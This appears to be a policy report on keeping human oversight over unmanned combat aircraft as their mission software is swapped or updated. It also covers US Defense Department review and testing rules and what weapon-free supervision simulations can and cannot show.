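Flight control can keep working without permission when the aircraft loses its link. It has to avoid other aircraft, stay inside the boundary and land without help, which is a good practical reason to keep it separate from the mission software. The aircraft should always save its record on board and send it when the link returns.

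If the Pentagon intended the aircraft to choose and attack new targets by itself whenever it lost contact, the aircraft would count as an autonomous weapon.

### Replacing one supplier's software with another's

The Air Force and its suppliers have tested the exchange of software several times. The table gives the dates as precisely as public accounts report them.

| Date | What happened | What it left untested |
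|---|---|---|
| Announced 12 February 2026 | Collins' Sidekick flew on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A | A change of software during a flight |
| Between February and mid-June 2026 | A YFQ-44A switched from Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice in a single flight | The launch of a weapon after the switch |
| Reported March 2026 | Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew combat manoeuvres with Hivemind, then returned to Northrop's Prism | The launch of a weapon after the switch |

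The February flights showed that A-GRA worked with two suppliers and two aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* reports that an operator on the ground sent commands to the YFQ-42A for more than four hours and the aircraft carried them out. The same page summarises a report that the Sidekick and Hivemind programs have each flown both companies' aircraft. This is stronger evidence for the architecture than if each aircraft had flown with only one program, because engineers are less likely to have tailored each program to a single design.

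The switches in flight went further by showing that a second program could take control of an aircraft already in the air, without landing to reload the software. The headline of Defense One's February article, *Flight tests validate mix-and-match approach to robot-wingman autonomy* (2026), now seems fair for flying and manoeuvring.

It would be premature to extend switching between suppliers' software to weapons use. Anduril's aircraft used Anduril's own software in the July missile test, so that test did not involve a change of supplier. No public account describes a switch while an attack was awaiting approval. In such a switch, the new software should start with the same geozones and time limits, but any approval the pilot gave based on the old software's report should not carry over.

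Testers could examine this in a simple simulation. They would give two suppliers' programs the same contacts, switch between the programs at different moments, and compare what each submitted for the pilot's approval. They could repeat the trial with a broken link and with a contact that turned out to be friendly.

### Australia's MQ-28

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, is a similar unmanned jet. Trevithick reports that one fired an AIM-120 and hit a jet-powered target drone in December 2025. A Turkish Kizilelma had also fired at a real target drone that month. Both tests came before the American aircraft's first missile shots, which used digital targets. A hit on a real drone is good evidence that the sensors, aircraft and missile worked together, but it doesn't show how well an operator could have stopped the attack.

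The Ghost Bat's connection to the American architecture is less clear. Liu and Noble include Boeing's June 2026 announcement of new capabilities for the aircraft in a list of A-GRA accomplishments. This suggests that Boeing is at least working with the standard, but it doesn't show that the aircraft complies with A-GRA or has flown with another company's mission software. If Australia adopts A-GRA, it will still have to decide for itself who may approve a shot, because a common approval message does not determine which officer has the authority to send it.

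## What happens to oversight when an aircraft's software is replaced

A hypothetical unmanned jet hunts mobile missile launchers. The Pentagon has fielded it as a semi-autonomous weapon, so its software finds vehicles and an operator selects every target. Like the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, it has an open architecture, and different companies supply its flight and mission software. In one year the Air Force buys a new route planner, a new target recogniser, and an "area mode" in which the software selects launchers by itself inside a box the operator draws on a map.

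| Change | Senior review | What testers must check again | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | Critical safety features, and any new flight behaviour | The Air Force; the Pentagon's operational test director can direct further tests |
| Target recogniser | No, if the operator still selects every target | The recogniser's accuracy in the aircraft, and how well operators judge its reports | The same |
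| Area mode | Yes, before formal development and again before fielding | The new mode, every way into and out of it, and possibly the whole aircraft | Three senior officials at each review |

### The route planner

Software that only plans routes doesn't affect who selects targets, so the aircraft keeps its exemption from senior review. But the flow chart for senior review covers modifications as well as new weapons, so programme staff should still check whether the exemption applies.

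They also have to test the new software. Once a weapon has been through its initial operational tests, the Department of Defense requires tests of any further change, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Testers should use automated tools where they can, and must look for new operating states. An operating state is a variable, or set of variables, that reflects the system's status. A "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move between states. For the hypothetical jet, a simplified version might look like this:

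| Current state | States it can enter next |
|---|---|
| Transit | Search |
| Search | Transit, track |
| Track | Search, await consent |
| Await consent | Track; release a weapon, but only if the operator approves |
| Release | Search, transit |

A planner that only finds shorter routes doesn't change this table. If it can also turn the aircraft away from a storm while the operator is considering an attack, it adds a transition from "await consent" to "transit". Testers would then need to check that the aircraft doesn't fire if an approval arrives a second after the turn.

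The operational test director can require tailored tests of each new or revised state. Changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole weapon, because a small change in the order of events can stop a safeguard from working.

### The target recogniser

The new recogniser also does not need senior review, because the operator still selects every target. The Pentagon has a rule about algorithms that "substantially differ" from the old ones, but it applies only to autonomous weapons that officials have already approved, so the Air Force could replace the jet's entire recogniser without triggering it.

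Yet this change could affect the operator's decisions more than any new route. Suppose the unit lets operators approve attacks only on vehicles that the software scores above 90. With the old recogniser, 98 of every 100 such vehicles were launchers. The new one finds launchers that the old one missed, but it gives higher scores, and only 90 of every 100 vehicles above the threshold are launchers. The operator has the same rule and the same screen, but ten of every 100 eligible vehicles are now not launchers, up from two.

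The transition table would not reveal the problem, because the aircraft still waits for approval before firing. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the directive doesn't specify whether a recogniser's accuracy is a "critical safety feature".

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, provides more detailed protection. It requires testers to evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the weapon and its users. They must examine how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside the conditions it was expected to handle, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour in time to prevent harm.

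The manual also calls for an independent set of test data that the developers never see, with examples unlike those used in training. This makes it harder for a supplier to tune a recogniser to the test. The test plan must identify what to test again whenever a supplier retrains a model, even on unchanged data, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model to fit another aircraft's computer.

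The manual's test procedures have two weaknesses. The programme manager, who is under pressure to deliver updates, writes the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. The procedures also exclude generative AI until test methods mature. They would cover a recogniser trained on labelled pictures, but if the Air Force later added a language model to summarise the scene for the operator, they would not cover the summaries.

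For weapons with a person in the loop, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends focusing on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations well enough for people to make informed decisions. The department's companion guide, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), says it is critical to test "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches the system's reliability.

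A sensible test of the new recogniser would show operators the same scenes with the old and new software and compare how many wrong vehicles they approve. If they approved more with the new software, the unit could raise its threshold or retrain its operators before using the update. Lawyers should also see the results, because the directive requires legal reviews of modifications as well as new weapons.

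### The area mode

Area mode adds one entry to the transition table, from "track" directly to "release". The operator still decides where the aircraft searches and for how long, but the software selects which launcher to attack. This makes the aircraft an autonomous weapon, even if crews rarely use the mode. None of the exemptions applies, because the aircraft attacks with explosives and isn't defending anything.

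The jet's years of service as a semi-autonomous weapon don't count as an earlier approval. The directive expressly includes modified non-autonomous weapons among those that need senior review.

The timing of the first review is less clear, because a supplier that adds area mode in a routine software release might never pass the milestones that mark the start of formal development. The safest reading is that officials should approve the idea before the Air Force pays anyone to build it for operational use, since a review after the code is finished would effectively be the second review.

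Testers would have to examine each way into and out of area mode. For example, they should check what the aircraft does if the operator cancels the mode just after the aircraft has selected a launcher, or if the link fails while the mode is on. The guidebook recommends verifying that a weapon with no person in the loop makes accurate decisions within the limits of what its commander intended. The operator can no longer reject a wrong vehicle, so a recogniser that was acceptable for suggesting targets may not be accurate enough for this mode.

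### When a change is "substantial"

Once officials have approved area mode, the "substantially differ" rule applies to later updates. A modified weapon needs a new senior review before formal development and again before fielding if it meets two conditions. Its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures must substantially differ from those of the approved system, and the change must take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval.

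The directive gives no threshold for "substantially". The results below are therefore judgements about how a careful reviewer would apply the rule.

| Change after area mode is approved | What differs | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The same recogniser runs faster, with identical outputs | Algorithm, slightly | Tests only |
| A neural network replaces a recogniser with hand-written rules | Algorithm | New review, unless the approval allowed for it |
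| The software may also attack fuel trucks | Targets | New review |
| The aircraft moves from empty desert to the edge of a city | Environment | New review |
| The aircraft protects a convoy instead of hunting launchers | Mission | New review, unless an exemption applies |
| The supplier retunes the recogniser against heated decoys | Countermeasures and algorithm | Depends on which decoys the reviewers considered |

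Whether a new use falls within the original approval therefore depends heavily on how that approval was worded. Approval of area mode for "missile launchers in unpopulated desert" plainly would not cover a move to a city, but approval for "military vehicles in all environments" would cover almost any use. A broad approval saves time later but leaves officials responsible for conditions in which nobody has tested the weapon.

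Ten releases that each change the recogniser a little might also add up to a different product. Under the text, the baseline for judging a modified weapon is the version that officials approved, not the previous release, so the total change should count. But this works only if the programme office keeps the approved version and regularly compares the current one with it.

The rule doesn't apply when the operating environment changes but the software stays the same. If the enemy starts building decoys that fool the recogniser, there is no modified weapon to send for review. The directive instead requires the service to monitor whether such a change calls for more tests. This is probably enough if commanders stop using area mode until testers have finished, but the directive doesn't require them to.

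### How an open architecture can help

When every supplier's recogniser uses the same messages, the Air Force can record reports, requests and approvals in one format. The guidebook lists built-in test instruments and easier comparison of competing products among the benefits of open architecture. Testers could replay last month's missions through the new recogniser and count how many wrong vehicles would now score above 90. They might find the problem in an afternoon, without flying the aircraft.

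The Air Force can also enforce limits outside the supplier's code. A separate weapon lock that checks for approval could also check the limits on area and time. The guidebook calls this kind of monitor runtime assurance, and recommends that programmes clearly define its duties and those of the software it monitors.

But a monitor can enforce only rules that depend on things it can measure. It can check the aircraft's position and the time of an approval much more easily than it can check whether a truck is a missile launcher. If the monitor could reliably tell launchers from trucks, the Air Force would want to use it as the recogniser.

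Replaceable parts make it easier to remove faulty software. The testing manual requires that a fielded system be able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs badly. But the earlier recogniser has to work with the current versions of the system's other parts, so testers should try reverting to it before a fault makes that necessary.

Open interfaces also reduce dependence on one company. The Air Force could reject a poor update, or refuse to buy from a supplier that withholds its test data, without grounding the aircraft. The Pentagon's order to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days shows how quickly the military can need a replacement.

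### Whether an open interface is itself a safeguard

A program can meet the interface standard without being accurate, though advocates of open architecture sometimes treat the interface as a safeguard. Both recognisers could pass a test of the interface and send a correctly formatted message that vehicle 17 is a launcher with a score of 93. Nothing in the message would show that one program is right 98 times in 100 and the other only 90.

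Safeguards do not require an open interface. A single company could build a closed aircraft with good logs, a separate weapon lock and a reliable earlier version of its software. If the contract gave investigators access to the source code and training data, they might learn more about a mistaken attack than they would from an open system whose suppliers shared only messages.

An open interface makes several safeguards cheaper to build and easier to keep when suppliers change, but someone still has to build them, test them and give them authority over the weapon. The guidebook recommends tests to verify that a programme has achieved its open-architecture goals, so labelling a system "open" isn't evidence that it has. It also warns that openness can give an adversary insight into a system's design.

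### Faults in combination and split responsibility

Suppose the new route planner saves fuel by flying the aircraft lower, and the new recogniser was trained on images taken at high altitude. Each passes its own tests, but together they make identification worse because the recogniser now receives images of vehicles from the side. The recogniser's supplier changed nothing, and the planner's supplier had no reason to test target recognition.

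The guidebook calls this "hidden coupling", in which modular design obscures how parts depend on each other and makes failures hard to diagnose. Testing every combination soon becomes expensive. Two aircraft designs, three mission programs and three recognisers make 18 combinations, and an update to one recogniser affects six of them. Testers would have to choose which to fly and rely on simulation for the rest.

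One case in the guidebook shows how much ordinary safety checks can miss. Before flight tests of an unmanned aircraft controlled by a neural network, a team of experts did a hazard analysis to find ways an instruction could cause harm. Their method covers cases where someone fails to give an instruction, gives one when they shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force too long or not long enough.

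The aircraft had already completed its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes when the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues concerned the handover between people and software. The procedures were ambiguous in places, and a manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might have been unsafe.

This is strong evidence that interactions are worth examining separately, although it is one case and involved flight safety, not target selection. The method also depends heavily on the experts who use it. It would suit the hypothetical jet because its most likely faults involve instructions, such as an approval that arrives late or applies to the wrong vehicle.

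Combined faults also make it harder to assign responsibility. After a mistaken attack, the planner's supplier could show that its route was safe, the recogniser's supplier could show that its product met the contract, and the aircraft's manufacturer could show that the missile fired as ordered. The operator approved the attack, but relied on information that nobody had tested in those conditions.

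The directive makes the military service responsible for testing, so the Air Force can't pass that duty to its suppliers. The Air Force should name one engineer or office responsible for each complete combination of software before units use it. Otherwise, an open architecture can leave the government responsible for the whole weapon while each contractor understands only a part.

### Updates that arrive faster than reviews

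Suppose a supplier releases a new version of its recogniser every two weeks, and a full round of tests and approvals takes three months. By the time officials decide on one version, about six newer ones are waiting. The Air Force could either delay updates, some of which fix dangerous faults, or give most of them a lighter check.

The guidebook favours lighter checks where engineers have isolated critical code from the rest. Its examples of critical code are flight control and the software that verifies a user's identity and permissions. Lighter checks are reasonable for a change to a map's colours. But a programme office could classify the recogniser as noncritical because it can't crash the aircraft, even though its errors could kill the wrong people. Anything that changes which vehicles an operator sees as targets should count as critical.

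The Pentagon prefers to buy software through the software acquisition pathway, which the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* describes as a way to deliver working software rapidly and in repeated releases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, studied whether the pathway gives programme offices enough guidance for AI. They invented two programmes and followed each through the pathway's planning phase: an AI system that recommends targets to a human operator, and conventional software that calculates fuel-efficient flight plans.

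The two cases closely resemble the hypothetical jet's recogniser and route planner. The researchers judged whether the Pentagon's rules and supporting guidance gave explicit, partial or no direction on five topics.

| Subject | Guidance for the AI targeting system | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for recording where training data came from or checking its labels |
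| Testing | Explicit | Good guidance exists, but much of it is in supplementary documents |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Management after fielding | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or renewed approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required oversight plan or fixed review |

The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner, whose logic people can inspect and whose results they can reproduce. For the targeting system, Lugo and Davis warned of "procedural flattening", in which staff treat a major change to a model as an ordinary software update. They also found that the pathway's main instruction has no fixed check that a programme has made human oversight technically possible before development begins.

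This supports the concern about the recogniser by showing a weakness in written guidance, but it doesn't show that any programme has made the mistake. Both cases were fictional, and the study stopped at planning, so it didn't observe how staff handle real updates. One researcher with experience in defence acquisition made all the judgements, and nobody independently repeated them. The study's list of documents also omits Directive 3000.09, which would add protections for an armed aircraft. Those protections would help more with area mode than with the recogniser, because senior review doesn't cover the recogniser.

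Lugo and Davis propose an AI branch of the pathway that would require plans specifying when a programme must monitor, retrain, roll back or reauthorise a model. This would suit the hypothetical jet, because the Air Force could agree in advance that a small drop in accuracy leads to further tests, while a larger drop returns the aircraft to the old recogniser until a named official approves the new one.

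### The September 2026 software guidance

The Pentagon has since put more emphasis on speed. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025) describes an effort, begun in April 2025, to reform how the Pentagon buys, tests and authorises secure software. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, goes further by telling staff to treat testing and deployment as "continuous activities, not final gates", and to delegate decisions to "the lowest practical level".

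Continuous testing could improve oversight of the recogniser. If testers automatically ran every release on the same recorded missions, they would notice a rise in wrong identifications within hours. A single large test before fielding can't detect a fault introduced by an update six months later. The guidebook also recommends testing throughout a system's life, but cautions that existing policy doesn't always support it and that combining different kinds of tests may be harder than planners assume.

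Delegation to a small software team carries more risk. The team may be the best judge of whether the code works, but it is poorly placed to decide how many misidentified vehicles an operator should have to catch. Commanders and senior officials should make that decision because they answer for the use of force.

The instruction requires programmes to set performance benchmarks for AI, meet them before deployment and keep monitoring them. Programmes must also design software with modular open systems, address recovery from faulty releases, and record the models, versions and important datasets used to generate or test software. That record would help investigators reconstruct what the recogniser's supplier had done.

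*Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. This requirement covers code that an AI tool writes. It doesn't require a person to approve a new recogniser merely because the recogniser uses AI or changes what operators see. The instruction's glossary doesn't define "safety-critical".

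The instruction does not waive senior review, so the Air Force could not use it to release area mode as a routine update. But the instruction's reference list includes neither Directive 3000.09 nor the manual on operational testing of AI. A software team working only from the instruction might not know that adding one transition could turn the aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

The Air Force could reduce that risk by adding two questions to the release form for every update: whether it changes who selects a target, and whether it changes what the operator learns about a target. Any update that changes who selects a target should go to the Pentagon's working group on autonomous weapons for advice on senior review. If an update changes what the operator learns, operators should try it in tests before anyone uses it on a mission.

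## How simulations model oversight without weapons or targeting

Much of the work of supervising an unmanned aircraft does not involve weapons. Operators read requests, decide how to answer them, notice when something has gone wrong and try to stop a machine in time. Researchers can study these tasks in a weapon-free oversight simulation, which models how people supervise autonomous machines but leaves out weapons, weapon effects and target selection.

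### The parts of a simulation

Suppose four simulated drones are photographing a bridge. When a drone detects a possible crack, it requests a supervisor's permission to leave its route and fly closer. It can hover for one minute while it waits, then must move on. The supervisor is in much the same position as an operator whose consent an armed aircraft needs.

| Part | In the bridge example | What designers have to choose |
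|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Four drones with a harmless task | How much they do alone and how often they fail |
| Requests | Permission to fly closer | What the operator sees, and what happens if nobody answers |
| Operator | A volunteer at a screen, or software that imitates one | How fast a modelled operator works, or how much training a volunteer gets |
| Delay | Five seconds each way on the radio link | Whether the delay varies |
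| Lost link | One drone drops out for 20 seconds | Whether it hovers, goes home or carries on |
| Stop command | The operator halts one drone or recalls all four | Whether the command can arrive late or fail |
| Log | The time of every request, answer and stop | What an investigator would need to replay the session |

A harmless task can still require judgment. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), a formation of simulated robots searches a 50-kilometre square for 30 survivors, and a supervisor chooses how widely the robots spread out. A tight formation is better at detecting survivors but searches more slowly, and the robots have limited fuel.

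Modelled operators are useful because researchers can run them thousands of times. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) used modelled staff to study robots that sometimes need help. One robot needed about 29 minutes of staff time a day, and four together needed between 96 and 100 minutes. With two robots, the average wait for help was 1.86 minutes under one dispatch method and 2.80 minutes under another, so changing the software can lengthen the wait even with the same number of robots.

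Human volunteers behave in ways nobody programmed, but they are harder to compare because each may face a different situation. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, solved this by recording a simulated robot's journeys through four tunnels in advance. All 27 participants saw the same robot get stuck in the same places. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, who gave the robot longer to free itself. A recording can't react, however, so each session had to end at the first intervention.

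### Why researchers leave weapons out

Many of these researchers study civilian problems that don't involve weapons. Hospitals, building inspectors and taxi companies also need to know how many machines one person can supervise.

Secrecy gives people who study military oversight a practical reason to simulate a harmless task. A realistic model of an armed aircraft needs data on missile range, sensor performance and rules of engagement, much of which governments keep secret. The software can be hard to obtain too. Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2022) built the combat simulator described in *ASA* for the Brazilian Air Force partly because many existing tools were commercial products or restricted to certain countries. Researchers can publish every detail of a simulated bridge inspection, which lets others repeat the experiment.

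Experiments on people also usually need approval from an ethics board. A board will probably approve a study in which volunteers look for cracks more readily than one in which they decide whom to kill, because some volunteers might find that decision distressing.

Safety matters less in a simulation, where nothing can explode, but it becomes important if the team later moves its software onto real drones. If the software has never contained a function for attacking targets, a bug can't trigger one.

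The best scientific reason for using a harmless task is that it isolates the supervision problem. If a simulated air strike goes wrong, the cause could be the missile, the target recogniser, the intelligence or the supervisor. A failure in the bridge inspection has far fewer possible causes. The Brazilian simulator has a different purpose. One study, which used the same missile model, simulated more than 50,000 launches to estimate a missile's maximum range. That estimate doesn't show whether an operator could have stopped a launch. But the simulator can run a scenario many times with different starting conditions, and oversight researchers could use the same technique.

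### A queue of requests

One simple approach is to model the operator as a queue. Let λ be the average number of requests that arrive per minute and μ the average number the operator can clear per minute when busy. In this model, requests arrive at random, one operator answers them in order, and handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones.

The chance that a request gets an answer within *t* minutes is then:

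1 − exp(−(μ − λ)*t*)

The operator is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time. A new request finds *n* others ahead of it with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and then takes *n* + 1 handling times to complete, including its own. Over all values of *n*, the total time is itself exponentially distributed, as Real Statistics' *M/M/1 Queueing Model* sets out, with rate μ(1 − ρ) = μ − λ, the operator's spare capacity.

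Suppose each drone at the bridge sends one request a minute and the operator takes an average of ten seconds to answer each one, so the service rate μ is 6 requests a minute.

| Drones | Time the operator is busy | Average time to an answer | Answered within a minute | Timely answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12 seconds | 99% | 60 |
| 2 | 33% | 15 seconds | 98% | 118 |
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds | 95% | 171 |
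| 4 | 67% | 30 seconds | 86% | 208 |
| 5 | 83% | 60 seconds | 63% | 190 |
| 6 | 100% | No stable average | The queue grows without bound | None in the long run |

Adding a fifth drone brings 60 more requests an hour, but the operator answers 18 fewer in time. A burst of requests creates a backlog, and the operator can't use idle time from an earlier quiet spell to clear it. The operator therefore falls behind with five drones, even though you might expect them to just keep up with six.

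If radio messages take five seconds each way, the operator has only 50 seconds of the minute left, and the share of timely answers falls to 81% with four drones and 57% with five.

Sztrik (2016) concedes in *Basic Queueing Theory* that assuming independent, exponentially distributed times is artificial. Each of the model's assumptions leaves out something that matters for supervision.

A simulation that generates requests for help at random leaves out events that cause many requests at once. If someone jams satellite navigation near the bridge, all the drones may need help at the same time. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimated that 19,072 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if each automated vehicle needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. But an emergency that affected many vehicles at once could produce 147,000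 simultaneous requests, or nearly eight for each operator.

A simulation with a fixed request rate leaves out what the vehicles do while they wait for an answer. A drone that hovers until it gets an answer can't send a second request, so six such drones could never have more than six requests waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models software agents that can keep looking for information after asking a person for it, and may no longer need the answer. The rate also depends on how software plans the work. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026), two simulated robots made 6.5 calls a day when the dispatch method took account of the help they would need, and 16.5 when it did not.

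Exponential handling times leave out the minimum time a person needs to think. If the average is ten seconds, the simulated operator answers almost one request in ten within a second, too fast to have read it. The model also keeps the operator's average speed constant, whereas a real person might tire, or hurry through a long queue by approving everything.

Requests wait in a single queue regardless of urgency, so a drone that is about to hit a cable waits behind one with a blurred photograph. Letting urgent requests go first would help, but the others would wait longer. In this model, the operator also has no other work, and no second operator can step in.

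The formula also describes the long run, so a short mission may end before a queue builds up. In the formula, late requests stay in the queue after the drone has moved on. If the software deleted them after a minute, the queue would stop growing without bound, but the operator would still miss many requests.

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) describes two ways to choose the number of supervisors. One uses measured arrival and service rates to reach a chosen level of reliability. The other staffs for the busiest moment in the data, which is safer when requests come in bursts but leaves many supervisors idle the rest of the time.

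### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many vehicles one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), proposed it as a measure of how much of a person's attention a robot needs. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives the formula:

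fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If a drone at the bridge works unattended for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/10, or six. The queue also grows without bound at six drones. An operator could reach this ceiling only if each drone needed attention just as the operator finished with the previous one. With random requests and a target of answering 95% within a minute, the same operator could manage only three drones.

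*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimated from tests of single robots that ten robots would occupy between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It similarly cautioned that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once.

Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), first placed simulated robots at random in a maze and timed how long they kept going. The results were too high, because real users often redirected a robot before it got stuck, or gave it only short trips because they didn't trust it. Olsen and Wood switched to "activity time", which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

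Olsen and Wood then held races in which groups of eight people searched mazes for prizes, each with 18 robots available. People kept an average of 1.5 robots active if the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 if the robots could plan a way around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the average for robots that could plan rose to 9.1. Fan-out therefore depends heavily on the robot and the task, so it is not a fixed limit on human ability. Olsen and Wood also expected interaction time to rise with the number of robots, because people need longer to monitor them and switch between them. A fan-out calculated from one robot's interaction time does not account for this increase.

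Some earlier studies found that one person could supervise at most eight to twelve robots. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examined one person supervising a far larger swarm, using evidence from military field exercises rather than a weapon-free simulation. According to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. Supervising 100 robots is plausible if one command directs many of them, because the commander then spends very little time on each, but this doesn't mean that one person could consider 100 separate requests.

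### Three experiments with people

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) asked six experienced drone pilots to supervise simulated inspections of five city buildings. Each pilot wore a headset showing a miniature three-dimensional model of the site and supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The pilots had to respond to navigation failures and collision warnings, and could fly one drone by hand while the others continued on their own. Three times in each session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

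| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status, from 0 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Awareness of the drones' status fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, while awareness of the mission held up fairly well. Status awareness matters more for oversight, because a pilot who knows that the inspection is nearly finished, but not which drone is lost, can't help that drone. Output per drone barely changed between 5 and 10 drones, so a manager who looked only at output would have missed the drop in awareness.

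The lower output per drone with 15 drones is harder to interpret. Together the drones covered about 480 of the 532 inspection points, so some may have had no points left to inspect. Olsen and Wood had the same problem in their mazes and called it task saturation. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 but treated it as an upper bound. They considered 5 to 10 drones more realistic, though that range is tentative because the study had only six pilots.

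In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how 23 people with no experience of remote control guided simulated automated cars through road works. Between one and four cars requested help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with them all. Participants used three methods in turn: choosing a path that the car suggested, placing points on the road, and drawing a route with the mouse.

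People missed more requests as the number of cars rose, especially when they had to draw routes for four cars. Average task load, on a 20-point scale, increased from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four. The method of choosing a route mattered about as much as the number of cars. Average load was 6.1 when people picked a suggested path and 9.7 when they drew one. This is good evidence that a better interface lets one person help more vehicles. But at least one suggested path was always suitable, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject the suggestions if all of them were bad.

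The number of vehicles can change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers reported its colour and rated their workload. Compared with when the swarm's size had stayed the same, they tended to report an equal or higher workload after it shrank slightly and an equal or lower one after it grew slightly. This pattern disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones, but accuracy fell after increases of that size.

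The task was very different from real supervision because the volunteers only watched, and software could often flag a missing drone. Still, the results suggest that an operator who has just handed over two drones may not immediately feel less busy. They also matter for the design of other experiments, such as the building inspection study. Its session with 5 drones always came either first or straight after the session with 15, so the earlier session could have affected the comparison.

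### What these simulations measure well

A weapon-free simulation can measure several parts of supervision precisely, because the researchers control when each problem starts and can record everything that follows:

- **Response time** runs from the moment a request appears to the moment the operator answers. The slowest answers matter more than the average if there is a deadline.
- **Workload** usually comes from questionnaires. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), seven participants rated mental demand, effort and frustration with and without help from AI.
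- **Missed alerts** are those the operator doesn't answer in time. Colley and colleagues also measured how long the cars stood neglected, which distinguishes a brief delay from a long one.
- **Successful stops** are those in which the vehicle halts before it reaches a set limit, however quickly the operator pressed the button.
- **Complete records** let someone who wasn't there work out what happened.

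Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres a second towards a boundary 40 metres away. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to press stop, the command takes half a second to arrive, and the drone needs 10 metres to brake. It stops after 30 metres. If the command takes 2 seconds to arrive, the drone needs 45 metres and crosses the boundary, even though the operator reacted just as quickly. A simulation can repeat this with hundreds of different delays to find how long the delay can be before the drone no longer stops in time.

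None of the three experiments reported how often people successfully stopped a vehicle. Xu and colleagues gave pilots a command that recalled every drone, but did not test it separately. Colley and colleagues deliberately left out radio delay, and acknowledged that their system lacked a quick way to delete a route and stop the car. Stop commands would be the most useful thing to test next for anyone writing rules on human intervention.

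Records need a separate test, because logging can fail without anyone noticing. Technical problems left Colley and colleagues without mouse data for their first three participants. Testers could give the log to someone who did not see the session and ask that person to reconstruct each request, answer and stop. They could then compare the reconstruction with the simulator's record of where every vehicle was.

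## What these simulations cannot establish about armed systems

Directive 3000.09 calls for human judgment "over the use of force". In the simulated bridge inspection, a supervisor judges whether a drone should fly closer to a possible crack, and nobody decides whether to use force. The simulation can show how quickly people answer requests, but not how well they would decide whether to attack.

A supervisor's decision at the bridge is poor evidence of how the same person would decide whether to approve a strike by a jet that hunts missile launchers. Both logs may show an operator approving a request after ten seconds, but the first approval risks some battery power, while the second may kill several people.

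### How the missing parts bias the results

Ambiguous targets make the real job slower than the simulated one. An operator can usually tell from a closer photograph whether a line on concrete is a crack, but a truck under a net may stay ambiguous however long the operator looks. In the simple queue model, if an operator with four aircraft needs an average of 14 seconds per request instead of 10, the share of requests answered within a minute falls from 86% to 25%. A simulation with clear-cut requests can therefore badly overestimate how many aircraft one person can supervise.

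The operator also has to look for civilians near the truck, and to keep looking after approving the attack in case someone walks into view. The bridge leaves out this work too, so the simulation again overestimates speed. But it may underestimate how careful operators would be, because a volunteer who wrongly approves a close-up loses nothing, and may click through requests that the same person would study closely if lives depended on the answer.

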